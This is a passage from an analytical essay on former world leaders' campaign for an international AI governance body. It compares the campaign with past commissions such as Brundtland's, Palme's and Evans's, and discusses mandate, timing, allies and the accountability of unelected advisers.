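| Allies in office | Brundtland herself | Four governments leading and about 15 signed up | Twenty governments made a similar call, but not the United States or China |
| Follow-up | Five years, up to Rio | A second letter within a year | Several declarations and a new programme, but The Elders dropped their original request |

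The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Evans disputed the value of a mandate. He had worked on commissions with every kind of sponsor, from the UN to private foundations, and thought the sponsor made no real difference to how governments received a report. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf's experience suggests he was partly right, since their mandate got them a hearing but not most of the reforms they proposed. A mandate probably matters most when an inquiry needs information that only governments or companies hold.

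Timing clearly matters, but it is hard to use as a guide because people usually decide that a campaign's timing was right only after it has succeeded. The Elders could reasonably have thought that May 2023, when the AI industry was issuing its own warnings, was an excellent time to ask for an AI agency.

A specific request is easier to judge in advance. Evans compares two reports on weapons of mass destruction that made many of the same recommendations. Hans Blix's commission published a long list in 2006 and had little effect on policymakers. In 2009 Evans's own commission sorted its recommendations into short-, medium- and long-term agendas and, he says, got a better reception. Evans is judging his own work, but the advice is sound. An adviser to health commissions makes a similar point in the Center for Policy Impact's *What makes a successful international global health or development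 commission?*, where the first of ten steps is to identify the specific gap a commission will fill. *AI Principles for Leaders*, with its one-word headings, is closer to Blix's list than to Evans's agendas.

Luck argued that a commission should publish its report around the middle of a project, not at the end, to leave time for follow-up. After Evans's 2009 commission published its report, one of its chairs visited about 40 countries in six months to promote it before a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even so, Evans admits that the commission had only a limited direct effect on the conference's text. As far as the public record shows, the Elders have done nothing on this scale for AI. They could start cheaply by visiting the governments that signed the September 2026 call and asking each what it will do next.

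Allies in office are probably the most important of the five, though the AI campaign's potential allies disagree. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft only affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. Two months earlier, the European Commission and several EU governments had signed the call for an international institution, so they evidently want cooperation on AI, but not in every form the UN might offer.

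The five conditions also do not include support from the countries whose absence would make an agreement useless. Brundtland could succeed with a phrase and a conference that every government found acceptable, but the Elders could meet all five conditions and still fail to persuade the United States or China.

A commission may be able to work on that problem by recruiting people who have worked inside the governments it needs to persuade. Palme's commission proposed that rivals should seek security together instead of against each other. Western governments mostly ignored the idea, but Evans credits one of the commission's members, the Soviet adviser Georgi Arbatov, with helping to carry it to Gorbachev. Australia's commission on eliminating nuclear weapons also recruited a sceptic, General Lee Butler, who had commanded America's strategic nuclear forces. He came to support abolition and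 kept promoting the commission's report after a new Australian government had disowned it.

The former leaders campaigning on AI have nobody quite like Arbatov or Butler. Luck warned that commissions of like-minded internationalists tend to lose the support of American conservatives, and President Trump's attack on "globalist" schemes suggests this is still a problem. A retired American general who doubts the case for an AI treaty, or a scientist whom Chinese officials trust, might help the campaign more than another former European prime minister.

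### Unelected advisers

Some people object to former leaders acting as advocates at all. Voters in one country chose them for a job that has ended, not to speak for humanity on AI, and nobody can remove them if they are wrong. Minas notes that Cooper himself recognised the lack of accountability, as well as the risk that leaders who ought to have left public life would go on doing harm.

The usual reply to the objection that former leaders are unelected is that they only advise governments, which can ignore them and usually do. Scientists, charities and company executives also lobby governments without being elected, and The Elders at least publish most of what they ask for.

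Sitting presidents still make the final decisions, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks former leaders are governing by stealth. But this answer works best when former leaders have little influence, so it is awkward for an advocacy group to rely on. If a private meeting with Santos changes a president's mind, people who could never get such a meeting have a reason to complain, even though the president made the decision.

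They could also reasonably ask whom the former leaders represent. Twenty of the 33 who signed the 2025 letter on inequality had led European countries, although Europe has only about a quarter of the UN's members. None came from the United States, China or India. Club de Madrid is not entirely to blame for this, since it admits only democratic leaders and Europe has produced many of them. Still, a government in Asia or Africa could reasonably doubt that such a group speaks for the world.

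The Elders could answer part of the objection by publishing which governments they meet about AI, what they ask for and how much each donor pays for the work. They might lose some meetings, because private diplomacy depends on discretion. They could protect most of that discretion by publishing a year late and leaving out what the other side said.
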